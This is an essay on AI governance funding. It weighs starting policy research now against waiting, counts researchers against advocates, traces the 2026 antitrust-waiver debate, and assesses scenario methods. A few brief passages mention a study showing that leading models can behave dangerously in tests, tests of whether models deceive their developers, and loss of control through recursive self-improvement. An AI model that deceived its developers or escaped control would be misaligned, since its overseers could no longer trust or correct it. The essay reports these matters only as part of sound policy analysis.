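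When davekasten later posted the memo, he added that he had heard from "some folks" that planning inspired by it was very helpful in responding to the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it is second-hand and he does not say who these people were or what they did differently. It also supports planning more than research, since a good list of contacts might have helped as much as a good proposal.

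An illustrative calculation shows why timing could matter so much. Suppose a proposal takes 18 months to write and a policy window has a 30 per cent chance of opening in any year. The chance that no window opens during those 18 months is 0.7^1.5, or about 59 per cent, so a team that starts now has a 41 per cent chance of missing the first window. A team that starts in two years would finish in three and a half years, and its chance of missing the first window is 1 − 0.7^3.5, or about 71 per cent.

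The table repeats the calculation for rarer and more frequent windows. The last column shows how many times more valuable the later proposal must be to make up for the delay.

| Yearly chance of a window | Misses the first window if work starts now | Misses it if work starts in two years | Extra value needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 31% | 1.2 times |
| 30% | 41% | 71% | 2 times |
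| 50% | 65% | 91% | 4 times |

The top row may be more realistic than it looks. Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, doubts that rapid progress in AI will reliably produce politically useful shocks, partly because safeguards may prevent much of the harm. The calculation also treats a proposal that misses the first window as worthless. At a 30 per cent chance per year, another window would open after about three years on average, and the proposal would be ready for it.

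### Whether it is better to wait

The main objection to starting now is that researchers will know much more later. In two years they may know whether wages are falling, which companies lead and what AI agents can do without supervision. A proposal based on those facts should be better than one based on guesses.

The table shows that with a 30 per cent yearly chance of a window, waiting two years makes sense only if the new information at least doubles the proposal's value. New information could easily add that much to a proposal for a tax on computing power, whose merits depend on how far automation has gone. It is less likely to do so for a system for reporting AI accidents, which would be useful in most scenarios and would itself produce some of the missing information. A team can also start now and revise as it learns.

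But revision costs money, and some work will become obsolete even if the team maintains it carefully. Suppose that in any year a finished proposal is as likely to become obsolete as a window is to open. A team that starts now would then have only about a 29 per cent chance of having a usable proposal when the first window opens. That is no better than its chance if it started two years later on a proposal that never became obsolete.

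A newer version of the objection is that AI will soon do this research faster and more cheaply. The research agenda Korinek described for the NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* includes using AI to improve economic research as well as studying AI's effects. Becker expects the AI transition to leave us with "digital workers" who can write the papers economists should have written. AI systems are improving so quickly that a tax study probably won't always take 18 months.

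Waiting for better AI to speed up the research is not necessarily sensible. If better AI arrives in a year and cuts the writing time to three months, a team that waits for it finishes after 15 months and misses the first window 36 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if it started now. If the team has to wait two years, it misses the first window 51 per cent of the time even if the AI writes the proposal instantly. A team that starts today can also switch to the better AI as soon as it arrives.

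The stronger reason to wait is cost. If research becomes ten times cheaper within two years, a funder that saves its money could buy ten studies instead of one. This would outweigh the delay in the 30 per cent case if the ten studies together were worth more than twice as much as the single study. That seems quite plausible for work that consists mostly of reading, modelling and drafting.

Other parts of the work will be harder to speed up. AI can't retroactively run a survey that nobody ran in 2026, and officials may take just as long to trust a new adviser or agree to share confidential data. A funder who expects research to become much cheaper soon should therefore spend first on data collection, relationships with officials and experienced staff, and leave more of the drafting for later.

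## The case that advocacy, not research, is in short supply

A finished proposal does little good in a policy window if nobody in power has heard of it. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small advocacy group in Washington, thinks most AI policy research is wasted this way. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a seven-post series from 2025, he argues that the field should move much of its money and staff from research to advocacy.

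He starts by distinguishing technical ideas from political ones. An engineer who finds a cheap way to make AI systems more reliable doesn't need a lobbyist, because AI companies already want reliable products. But companies will fight a proposed rule that would delay a profitable product, and most legislators will never come across it.

Green-Lowe estimates how little time a congressional aide has for each policy proposal. A hard-working aide works 3,000 hours a year across about six policy areas, which leaves 500 hours for technology. If technology covers 20 topics, with 25 live proposals on each, every proposal gets one hour a year, and interruptions cut that to perhaps 20 or 30 minutes. In practice, aides ignore most proposals and spend days on a few, so an advocate's job is largely to get a proposal among those few.

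He also found that many offices lacked basic facts. In December 2024, at least five were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. The following April, the director of a district office asked him for material explaining what a data centre is, which takes no new research to answer.

Green-Lowe ranks work by its distance from the decisions of legislators and regulators. Advocates, who persuade them, are one step away, and drafters, who write the texts that advocates promote, are two. Commentary on proposals is three steps away, and general theory is four. Korinek and Lockwood's tax paper would be at least three steps away, since it compares taxes but contains no bill. At each step, the work can fail to reach anyone.

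### Counting researchers and advocates

To measure the imbalance, Green-Lowe sorted people by job title, using the websites of organisations he knew and, to a lesser extent, LinkedIn. He counted researchers, fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government relations staff, communications directors and engagement specialists as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisation did. He left out government employees, most professors and students, technical safety researchers, and anyone who seemed to oppose all coordination on AI.

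He arrived at 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates working on AI governance in the United States, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. He is confident that the true ratio, by his method, is between 3 and 4. But the list took him only a few hours, he made what he calls snap judgments about who belonged on it, and he shares it only on request.

The table shows how the ratio changes under different choices. The second, third and fourth rows add people Green-Lowe deliberately left out: CAIP's own staff of ten, who were about to lose their jobs; the forecasting group Epoch AI; and GovAI and two other organisations in Britain. The last row is hypothetical.

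| Choice | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Add CAIP's staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Add Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Add 64 researchers in Britain | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| Reclassify a fifth of the researchers as advocates | 162 | 96.25 | 1.7 |

Reclassifying people would change the ratio of researchers to advocates more than adding people would. For example, a policy analyst who spends most of the week briefing congressional aides has the title of a researcher but works mainly as an advocate. Green-Lowe allows for this by assuming that researchers spend 10 per cent of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professionals. That still leaves nearly three researchers per advocate. But the 10 per cent is a guess, and nobody can confirm it from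 job titles.

Even if we knew the exact ratio, we wouldn't know what it should be. Green-Lowe argues that research helps only if advocates use it, much as a surveyor's work helps only if builders use it. One surveyor is very useful to a crew of a thousand and nearly useless to a crew of two. He describes the value of the whole effort as roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of the ideas and P is the power of the advocacy.

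If Q rises in proportion to the number of researchers and P in proportion to the number of advocates, the best division of his 258 people is half and half, which would raise the product by about 48 per cent. He wants advocates to outnumber researchers, which is best only if research has more sharply diminishing returns than advocacy. If Q rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, for example, the best division is two advocates per researcher, and moving to it would double the product. Both estimates assume that a researcher who changes jobs makes an average advocate, which is probably optimistic.

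The argument depends heavily on how quickly extra research stops being useful. The returns have probably fallen a long way for general papers on why advanced AI needs oversight, but much less for detailed institutional design, which academics have little reason to do.

### Eleven orphaned policies

Green-Lowe's best evidence that general ideas are plentiful is a list of eleven "orphaned" policies, which researchers had proposed but nobody had fully worked out and taken to decision-makers. The policies are a windfall profits clause, an antitrust waiver, strict liability for AI harms, visas for AI researchers, compulsory insurance, public grants for safety research, an international crisis hotline, monitoring of computing power, limits on autonomous weapons, industry standards, and model access for outside researchers.

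The antitrust waiver shows that a policy idea can be published without anyone drafting the document needed to carry it out. US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so AI companies that jointly promise to meet a safety standard might face a lawsuit. In 2021, the Institute for Law & AI suggested that the government promise not to prosecute them for discussing minimum standards. Four years later, as far as Green-Lowe knew, nobody had drafted the letter that the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division would need to sign. He thought companies had little fear of prosecution for such talks, but that the possibility gave executives a convenient excuse to avoid them.

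The letter would be short, but its drafter would have to make difficult choices about which conduct to protect, who may attend the talks, which topics are off limits and when the promise expires. Exchanging safety test results is fairly easy to defend, but an agreement to slow development is much harder because a court could see it as competitors restricting output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, finds only partial protection in existing statutes. Since a promise from the Justice Department doesn't stop private parties from suing, complete protection would take an act of Congress.

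In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow its most advanced work until safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX joined him the same day. Amodei also wanted a narrow antitrust waiver, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. That month, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that the idea had reached the Senate. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

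Opposition formed within weeks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects reactions from current and former officials. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the largest firms from competition. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said the law already allows legitimate cooperation on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* was more helpful to the companies, pointing them to several existing legal routes.

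The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance. One model for it is a 2014 statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks, but Mondaq notes that the statement doesn't necessarily settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a slowdown agreement needs special protection.

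This history supports Green-Lowe on one point, since the idea had little effect as a paper and Washington began debating it when influential people backed it. But most of these backers were companies that stood to benefit, which made officials suspicious. And once the idea had attention, someone still had to research how to permit a slowdown without letting the largest firms shut out their rivals. It would have been useful to have a good answer ready in September.

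Several other gaps on the list are also research tasks. CAIP wanted AI developers to carry insurance, but never satisfactorily worked out how much coverage to require. Green-Lowe suggests studying how insurers set deductibles, exclusions and reinsurance, then asking an actuary to price a sample policy. For monitoring computing power, he wants estimates of what tracking features on chips would cost and how long they would take to develop. For autonomous weapons, he wants a better technical basis for a proposed ban on those lighter than 400 grams, a figure that seems to come from an 1868 declaration about exploding musket balls.

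He wants perhaps 10 or 20 per cent of the field to do drafting and similar work. So he is partly complaining that researchers choose the wrong questions, and a funder could respond by paying for different research.

### Two later versions of the argument

Michael Dickens also favoured advocacy in a 2025 review for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that commissioned him to find neglected projects. The review covers 34 areas of interest and identifies 77 organisations. Dickens had three months and no background in policy, so he concentrated on two subjects, advocacy about extinction risk and the effects of AI on animals. The conclusions are his own, not those of Rethink Priorities.

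He prefers advocacy mainly because it is much more neglected than research. He also thinks time is probably short. Ideally, he writes, researchers would spend 10 to 20 years reaching a consensus on how to govern AI, and advocates would then promote it. If transformative AI arrives in under ten years, that consensus will come too late. He recommends talking to policymakers about extinction risk and writing legislation to reduce it, though writing legislation is at least half research.

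The review's summary, which Rethink Priorities prepared, puts spending on getting safety ideas adopted at less than 10 per cent of spending on research. That figure comes from quick estimates. The research total also includes technical work on AI systems, so the figure doesn't show how spending on advocacy compares with spending on policy research alone. Dickens cites Green-Lowe on that comparison.

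*The bottleneck is political will not research*, the 2026 post cited earlier as an example of this view, uses the same 3.6 to 1 ratio, so it adds no independent support for the number. Its author, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, runs CeSIA, a French think tank that does this kind of advocacy, and he tells readers to discount his view accordingly. He would like at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many.

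Segerie adds new evidence about what officials hear. CeSIA searched 1,534 written submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance and found one that mentioned "takeover" and fewer than 1 per cent that mentioned existential risk. The search matched exact words, so it could miss submissions that expressed the same idea differently. A reader used an AI model to search for the idea itself and found that 108 submissions, or 7 per cent, raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie then went back to 64 submissions that CeSIA's own tool had flagged and found about nine that clearly discussed human extinction or disempowerment.

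He attributes part of this silence to caution. About ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for international limits on AI, wrote a joint submission to one consultation that named no risks, because they feared officials would stop reading if it did. CeSIA declined to sign, although it had removed a page about risks from its own website. More advocates would not help much if they were all this cautious.

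Persuasion also takes repetition. Segerie cites a study of long doorstep conversations, one of the most effective methods known, which found that ten minutes changed attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional staff in two years, fewer than one for each of the 535 voting members. If every office needed three meetings, a group working at that rate would take about eight years. This estimate is a better argument for hiring advocates than the ratio, because it is based on how much work there is to do.

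### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

CAIP closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. It had promoted a licensing system for the most powerful AI models, along with smaller measures such as whistleblower protection. It held eight briefings for congressional staff, and congressional offices accepted its changes to draft bills in three cases. A former employee who wrote about the closure said nobody really knew how much difference the group had made.

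The same account blames both CAIP and its funders. CAIP hired too quickly and put people in roles that didn't suit them. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two of the founding team left early. Funders demanded more of advocacy groups than of research groups because they worried that a clumsy campaign would do harm or use up policymakers' patience. *An Activist View of AI Governance* also criticises grantmakers' backgrounds and procedures.

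Tax law contributes to the imbalance. American charities can do only limited lobbying. Groups organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code can lobby without limit, but donations to them aren't tax-deductible, and many foundations avoid them. Research would therefore attract more money than lobbying even if every donor thought the two equally valuable.

CAIP's closure is weak evidence of a general shortage, since a badly run group can fail in a well-funded field. The former employee concluded while writing the account that CAIP's mistakes had probably mattered more than first thought. Some funders did support advocacy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker concerned with AI risk, backed CAIP more than once, and Open Philanthropy gave $3 million to another lobbying group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, in 2024.

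### Whether advocacy could make things worse

A successful campaign for a bad law can do lasting damage, which is a more serious risk than wasting money on research. Green-Lowe thinks the stakes justify that risk. He estimates that CAIP's licensing system would cost companies about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million. At $1 million per life, a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing a billion deaths is worth $1 trillion.

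The same arithmetic applies to mistakes. A law that made such a disaster 0.1 per cent more likely, perhaps by putting a more reckless developer in the lead, would cost $1 trillion too. The calculation shows that getting the policy right matters enormously, but not which policy is right, and that uncertainty held back at least one funder. Muehlhauser wrote in 2021 that there was no consensus on how best to respond to AI, and by 2023 he had only a tentative list of policies he thought would help. Green-Lowe considers such caution out of date.

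Green-Lowe and Dickens both think that legislators can correct a flawed law later. CAIP's bill would have created an office to keep its technical thresholds current. Dickens briefly reviewed historical cases and found that weak regulation led to stronger regulation more often than not, though sometimes the opposite happened. But Congress rarely repeals a law outright, and correcting one takes the same scarce attention as passing it. Advocates would be less likely to leave a flawed law in place if they pressed for the preparatory steps that the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) calls radical optionality.

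Advocacy can also make an issue partisan or provoke a backlash. Dickens found in earlier research that peaceful protests tend to increase public support, and he infers that milder forms of advocacy are unlikely to backfire, though he admits he has no direct evidence for this. But he believes that talking up the importance of AI has encouraged people to build it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a violent attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn public anger into political action.

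Advocates also depend on research in their daily work. Segerie accepts that raising awareness can backfire when campaigners have nothing specific to ask for, though he thinks they now have plenty. He uses a paper on "agentic misalignment" in all his presentations to policymakers because it shows that leading AI models can behave dangerously in tests. He also wants more research on which arguments change officials' minds, since almost nobody studies this systematically.

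Sometimes research reaches officials without much of a campaign. The OBR had a duty to report on fiscal risks and employed economists who could read a technical paper, and its staff cited Korinek and Lockwood within months. Green-Lowe's overworked congressional aide had neither that duty nor that expert support, so Green-Lowe's argument is probably strongest for legislatures and weakest for agencies with expert staff.

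### After the surge of attention in 2026

Green-Lowe made his count before AI became a major political issue, and it is now badly out of date. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reported that early in 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. If a full-time advocate costs $200,000 a year, that gift could pay for 100 advocates for a year, nearly twice as many as Green-Lowe found in the whole country. But campaign groups spend heavily on advertising, so the number of people who meet with congressional staff has probably grown much less than the funding.

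Advocates for AI safeguards face opponents who also have money. Leading the Future, which supports candidates it considers friendly to AI, had already raised more than $50 million when Transformer described the year's first contests. Advocates may therefore need more staff just to maintain their influence.

It is hard to tell what advocates' work achieves, even in a clear victory. On 30 June 2025, Transformer's editor wrote that the AI safety movement kept losing every major policy fight. Less than a day later, Senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned a deal she had made, and a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws collapsed, as Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts. Many groups had opposed the moratorium for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk.

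By mid-2026, about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, but Segerie counts only about three who have reached the highest of his levels of commitment. The European ministers' advisers he met took cyberattacks more seriously because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, but they showed little interest beyond that.

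The surge therefore weakens the claim that politicians have never heard of these risks, but there is still plenty of work for advocates who can explain them. It also makes drafting more urgent. When the waiver came up in September, legislators needed a text that dealt with the objections, and a broad case for cooperation on safety was no longer much use.

How far a funder should favour advocacy also depends on the subject. Green-Lowe's ratio describes AI governance as a whole, and most of his examples concern catastrophic risk. There may be too few of both researchers and advocates working on public finance, where a Convergence Analysis fellow could name hardly anyone who had modelled transformative AI. A lobbyist who persuaded a senator to prepare for falling wage-tax revenue would soon need an economist to say which tax should replace that revenue and how much the new tax would raise.

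## The case that the scenarios are too uncertain to guide funding or policy

Hiring that economist makes sense only if the scenario deserves attention. Some people doubt that it does because they think a collapse in wages or a loss of control over AI is improbable. Others think these futures are so vaguely defined that we can learn little about them through research. Still others object that attention to imagined futures takes money and political effort away from people whom AI already harms, or that it serves the AI industry.

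Critics often combine these objections, but they need different answers. Rapid progress in AI can make a scenario more probable without making it easier to study, and it can't determine whose problems a funder should put first.

### Whether the scenarios are improbable

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, made an influential case against expecting sudden change from AI in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A "normal" technology in their sense can still have major effects. In a lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution, so the technology he describes would count as transformative AI under Karnofsky's definition. He and Kapoor differ from many forecasters mainly in expecting the large economic effects to take decades and people to remain in charge.

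A new AI method affects the economy only after companies build products with it and organisations rearrange their work around those products. Electric power showed up in productivity statistics nearly forty years after Edison's first generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines to benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor saw a similar lag in generative AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used it, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

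An older argument was about the technology itself. In *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Holland Michel (2023) criticised governments for assuming that AI could eventually do anything that needs human intelligence. He pointed to language models that could write a passable school essay but made unpredictable errors, and to self-driving cars that companies still couldn't deploy at scale.

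Those examples are now out of date. AI systems now make important mathematical discoveries, and *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes self-driving cars as safer than human drivers. Chatham House has itself begun to publish advice on preparing for an AI crisis, in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026).

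The forecast of slow economic change is harder to judge. When Kapoor and Narayanan returned to it in May 2026, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, US growth was about average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. But ordinary figures in 2026 are weak evidence for the forecast, because some of the faster scenarios also predict them. In the Government Office for Science's Transformation Economy, AI can't automate most of a remote worker's tasks until 2029. RAND (2025) judged that AI matching people at most useful cognitive work could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier.

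The forecast could fail if AI systems automate AI research and so speed up their own development, a process called recursive self-improvement. Narayanan says his framework holds "unless and until" something like this happens. In November 2026 he, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani founded the research organisation STABL, and one of its main projects is to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They report that in an early test of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers AI agents produced. The test was small, and they plan to repeat it as models improve.

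Even if the economy changes slowly, misuse could spread quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker doesn't have to wait for companies to reorganise their work. AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons could therefore arrive long before mass unemployment.

So funders can no longer dismiss this research on the grounds that the necessary capabilities are improbable. But the possibility of slow adoption still affects what they should fund first. If wages take thirty years to collapse, a detailed tax plan written today will probably be obsolete when a government needs it, but a plan for responding to AI-assisted attacks could be useful next year. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, even Narayanan calls mass unemployment and threats to human existence valid things to worry about, and says he is glad people study them.

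### Whether the scenarios are clear enough to study

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to putting probabilities on these scenarios, and this objection would hold even if AI progress were very fast. People usually base a probability on past cases, as an insurer does with car accidents, or on a precise model, as a poker player does with the known contents of a deck. There are no comparable past cases for a transition to transformative AI and no precise model of it, so forecasters rely on personal judgment, and their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more.

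This is a serious problem for expected-value calculations like the one for the tax study. It gets worse when nobody knows whether a policy would help or harm. For example, licensing the developers of powerful AI might help contain a system that people couldn't otherwise control, but if AI stays easy to control, licensing might mostly protect large companies from competition.

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that licensing is worth 100 if AI proves hard to control and −10 if it doesn't. Better defences against cyberattacks and other misuse are worth 20 if AI proves hard to control and 5 if it doesn't. The table shows each policy's expected value at three probabilities that AI proves hard to control.

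| Chance that AI proves hard to control | Licensing | Better defences |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −8.9 | 5.2 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 45.0 | 12.5 |

Better defences are worth having at any probability, but licensing does harm on average if the probability is below about 9 per cent, and is the better option only above about 16 per cent. If credible estimates fall on both sides of those thresholds, a government can't use the calculation to decide whether to license anyone.

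That is roughly why Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand shocks and limit the damage. But as the bottom row of the table shows, a government with good reason to think control will be hard would give up most of the available benefit by choosing defences instead of licences.

They sort resilience policies into four groups and expect three of them to help whatever happens. Those three are broad support for institutions such as the free press, preparation such as hiring technical experts into government, and specific measures such as early warning systems and whistleblower protection. The fourth includes releasing AI models openly, which could make a superintelligent system harder to contain.

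*Radical Optionality* also recommends several of these measures, although Winter and Bullock start from the view that transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years. When people with such different expectations recommend the same measures, a funder has good reason to pay for research on how to carry them out.

Uncertainty is therefore a stronger objection to betting on one particular future than to research in general. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for an industrial society but could not have predicted electricity. They want more funding for research on AI's risks and benefits, especially neglected questions such as how criminals actually use AI.

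Under one definition, a risk is speculative if the true risk might be zero and further research could settle the matter. In early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid called YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the question. Some AI research can reduce uncertainty in a similar way, such as tests of whether models deceive their developers. A study of consumption tax, by contrast, is useful because it provides an answer in advance in case wages fall, so better measurement of whether they will fall can't replace it.

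In his recommendations for Chatham House, Holland Michel advises officials to say openly when a policy depends on an assumption, and to work out what happens if the assumption is wrong. For example, if a policy depends on AI continuing to improve steadily, they should ask what would be lost if improvement stopped. This advice has held up better than his examples, and it applies equally to a policy that assumes AI will stay limited.

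### How much evidence to demand

A related dispute is over how much evidence governments need before they act. In 2024, Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, including Narayanan, called for AI policy based on science and evidence. They argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting highly committal policies.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which distinguishes rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind of rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is the second. They accept that weak evidence can justify delaying a ban, but they think it is a reason to hurry with disclosure rules, which produce the missing evidence and usually cost companies much less.

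They list fifteen such measures, including a register of advanced models, independent risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. By their count, the European Union fully met nine of them in February 2025, while Britain and the United States met one each.

They also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's long campaign to delay regulation. Five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. The article later acknowledged that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

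The comparison with tobacco is limited because tobacco companies cast doubt on evidence of harm that smokers were already suffering. No economy without wages exists, so there is no data on one to hide. The comparison works better where AI companies hold relevant evidence, such as internal test results. Casper and colleagues have a stronger argument about harms without precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and engineers neglected safety warnings partly because of that record.

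The two sides have since moved closer together. By mid-2025, Bommasani and other supporters of evidence-based policy were urging governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harm and protect outside researchers. Bommasani also led a California report that, according to his biography, resulted in the first US laws on the most advanced AI models. So people who demand evidence can still support government action. The remaining disagreement is mostly about rules that restrict what developers may build or release.

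Supporters of evidence-based policy also recommend deciding in advance how a government should respond to particular evidence. People who disagree about when wages will fall could still agree on what to do if they fell. A finance ministry might commit to bringing forward a consumption tax reform if the wage share dropped by three percentage points in two years. Someone would have to design the reform and choose the threshold before the drop, so even a strict evidence-based approach needs some speculative policy research.

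### Policies that work in several futures

One way to handle unreliable probabilities is to look for robust policies. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, tried this for the European Union. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, described five futures for it:

- Plateau, in which progress slows.
- Big AI, in which a few companies dominate.
- Arms Race, in which the United States and China compete over AI.
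- Diplomacy, in which an accident or strong evidence of danger leads governments to cooperate.
- Takeoff, in which AI systems automate their own development.

In the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*, evaluators scored more than forty proposals for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across the five futures. Each evaluator also rated their confidence in every proposal and chose ten favourites. The Centre kept the twenty that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and favourites, and flagged any that three or more evaluators thought could do significant harm in a particular future.

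One of the twenty is a unified European capital market, which would let investors move money between member states without dealing with 27 sets of rules. The Centre considers it critical in Big AI and Arms Race, because companies would need huge sums to compete. It would help Europe mobilise money quickly in Takeoff and bring more capabilities to negotiations in Diplomacy. In Plateau it would still fund wider use of AI, though the need would be less urgent. Protecting national tax revenue against job losses from AI is also on the list, as a reform that would take a long time.

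The capital markets example shows a weakness of the method. Mario Draghi's well-known report on European competitiveness had already recommended the reform, and half of the Centre's twenty proposals aren't specific to AI. If a search for robust policies mostly finds reforms that economists already wanted, governments learn little from it, though it can still help them decide which of those reforms to do first.

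The ratings are also opinions, and they depend on which futures the Centre chose to include, so a policy that works in all five could fail in a sixth. The Centre warns that adopting only some of the measures may not achieve even part of the intended results, because many of them depend on one another. For example, its proposed European AI laboratory would need the computing power that another proposal is meant to provide. Politicians rarely adopt a whole package, so this one may be much less robust to politics than to changes in technology.

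A funder who supported only robust policies would also neglect plans that matter enormously in one scenario and hardly at all in the others, such as an agreement between the United States and China to halt AI development. It makes sense to spend some money on these plans, as long as nobody has to adopt them before the scenario looks likely.

### Writing out one future in detail

Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo propose a different test in the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025). They ask anyone proposing a policy to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer has to say what happens next and whether every government and company is acting in its own interests. If the writer can't produce such a story, the proposal probably has a serious flaw.

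Turner and Kokotajlo found a flaw in their own plans this way. They were writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either builds an AI system that codes better than any human. They realised neither country could easily check whether the other was keeping its promise, because much of the technology for doing so didn't exist. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and changed what they recommend governments do today.

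This kind of result is very useful to a funder because it shows which research has to come first. Negotiating a treaty can wait until there is political interest, but the technology to verify it may take years to develop.

The test can also expose a bad analogy, such as expecting retraining to work for AI because displaced workers found new jobs after earlier waves of automation. Turner and Kokotajlo ask what happens after AI automates all office work. Some workers might move into manual jobs, but automated researchers could then solve robotics and automate those jobs too. This is why the table of fiscal measures above rates retraining as little use under near-total automation.

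The method is better at finding flaws than at showing that a policy will work. If each step in a ten-step story has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only an 11 per cent chance of coming true. Turner and Kokotajlo accept that one successful story isn't enough. They compare it to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which doesn't guarantee the contract but helps the client reject unrealistic plans.

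People can also choose stories that suit their views. Turner and Kokotajlo argue that making AI companies legally liable for harm would do little in a race between two companies that may both be losing control of their systems. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI would write a different story, in which courts still work and liability makes companies more careful. Writing scenarios can't settle which story is more likely, but it shows the two sides where they disagree.

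The AI Futures Project has since written a much longer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes a way to delay superintelligence. Even a detailed plan can fail if governments don't want it. By the time of Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040*, Kokotajlo had changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan.

Both methods partly address the complaint that the scenarios are too vague to study, because they can improve a proposal without a precise probability for any scenario. They work best together, since a search across many futures can miss a practical obstacle that a detailed story would reveal, while a single story can make one future seem more likely than it is.

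### Present harms and the interests of the industry

Better methods don't address the objection that the money should go elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, the most important risks are job losses in particular occupations, inequality, surveillance and damage to democracy. These arise when people and organisations use AI for their own ends, and many have already begun. Some critics go further, including Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education and titled a November 2026 talk *Refusing "Normal Technology"*.

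Holland Michel adds that common assumptions about AI tend to serve a narrow but powerful set of interests. For example, officials who believe that countries are racing to develop AI have a reason to support its developers and to worry less about the people it affects. He wants officials to ask whom each assumption serves, and to hear from people outside the technology industry and the richest countries.

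Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, is acting on a similar concern. It describes itself as a five-year, $500 million initiative (Humanity AI, 2026). In September 2026 it offered $10 million, 2 per cent of that total, for projects in education, work and the economy, and the arts. It requires that the people most affected by AI set the projects' goals and lead the work.

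Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million, with enough money for 10 grants of the largest size or about 130 of the smallest. Its examples include workers challenging their employers' AI surveillance and teachers holding an assembly to write AI guidelines for schools. It excludes projects that are mainly research and don't advance community leadership and action. An economist who wanted to study taxation after wages collapse would therefore have little chance, even though work and the economy are among the call's main subjects.

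The call doesn't show that speculative research has taken money from present concerns. If anything, the coalition's size shows that major foundations are willing to fund work on the effects people already face. The Packard Foundation belongs to the coalition and also funds the scientists' dialogues on AI safety described earlier, so it evidently doesn't see the two kinds of work as alternatives.

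Competition for political attention is a more serious concern. A congressional aide with limited time may have to choose between a bill on workplace surveillance and one on superintelligence. But the subjects overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor include concentrated power and inequality among the risks of normal AI, and both are also central to speculative research. A study of how to keep one company from controlling essential AI services could be useful now and much more important later.

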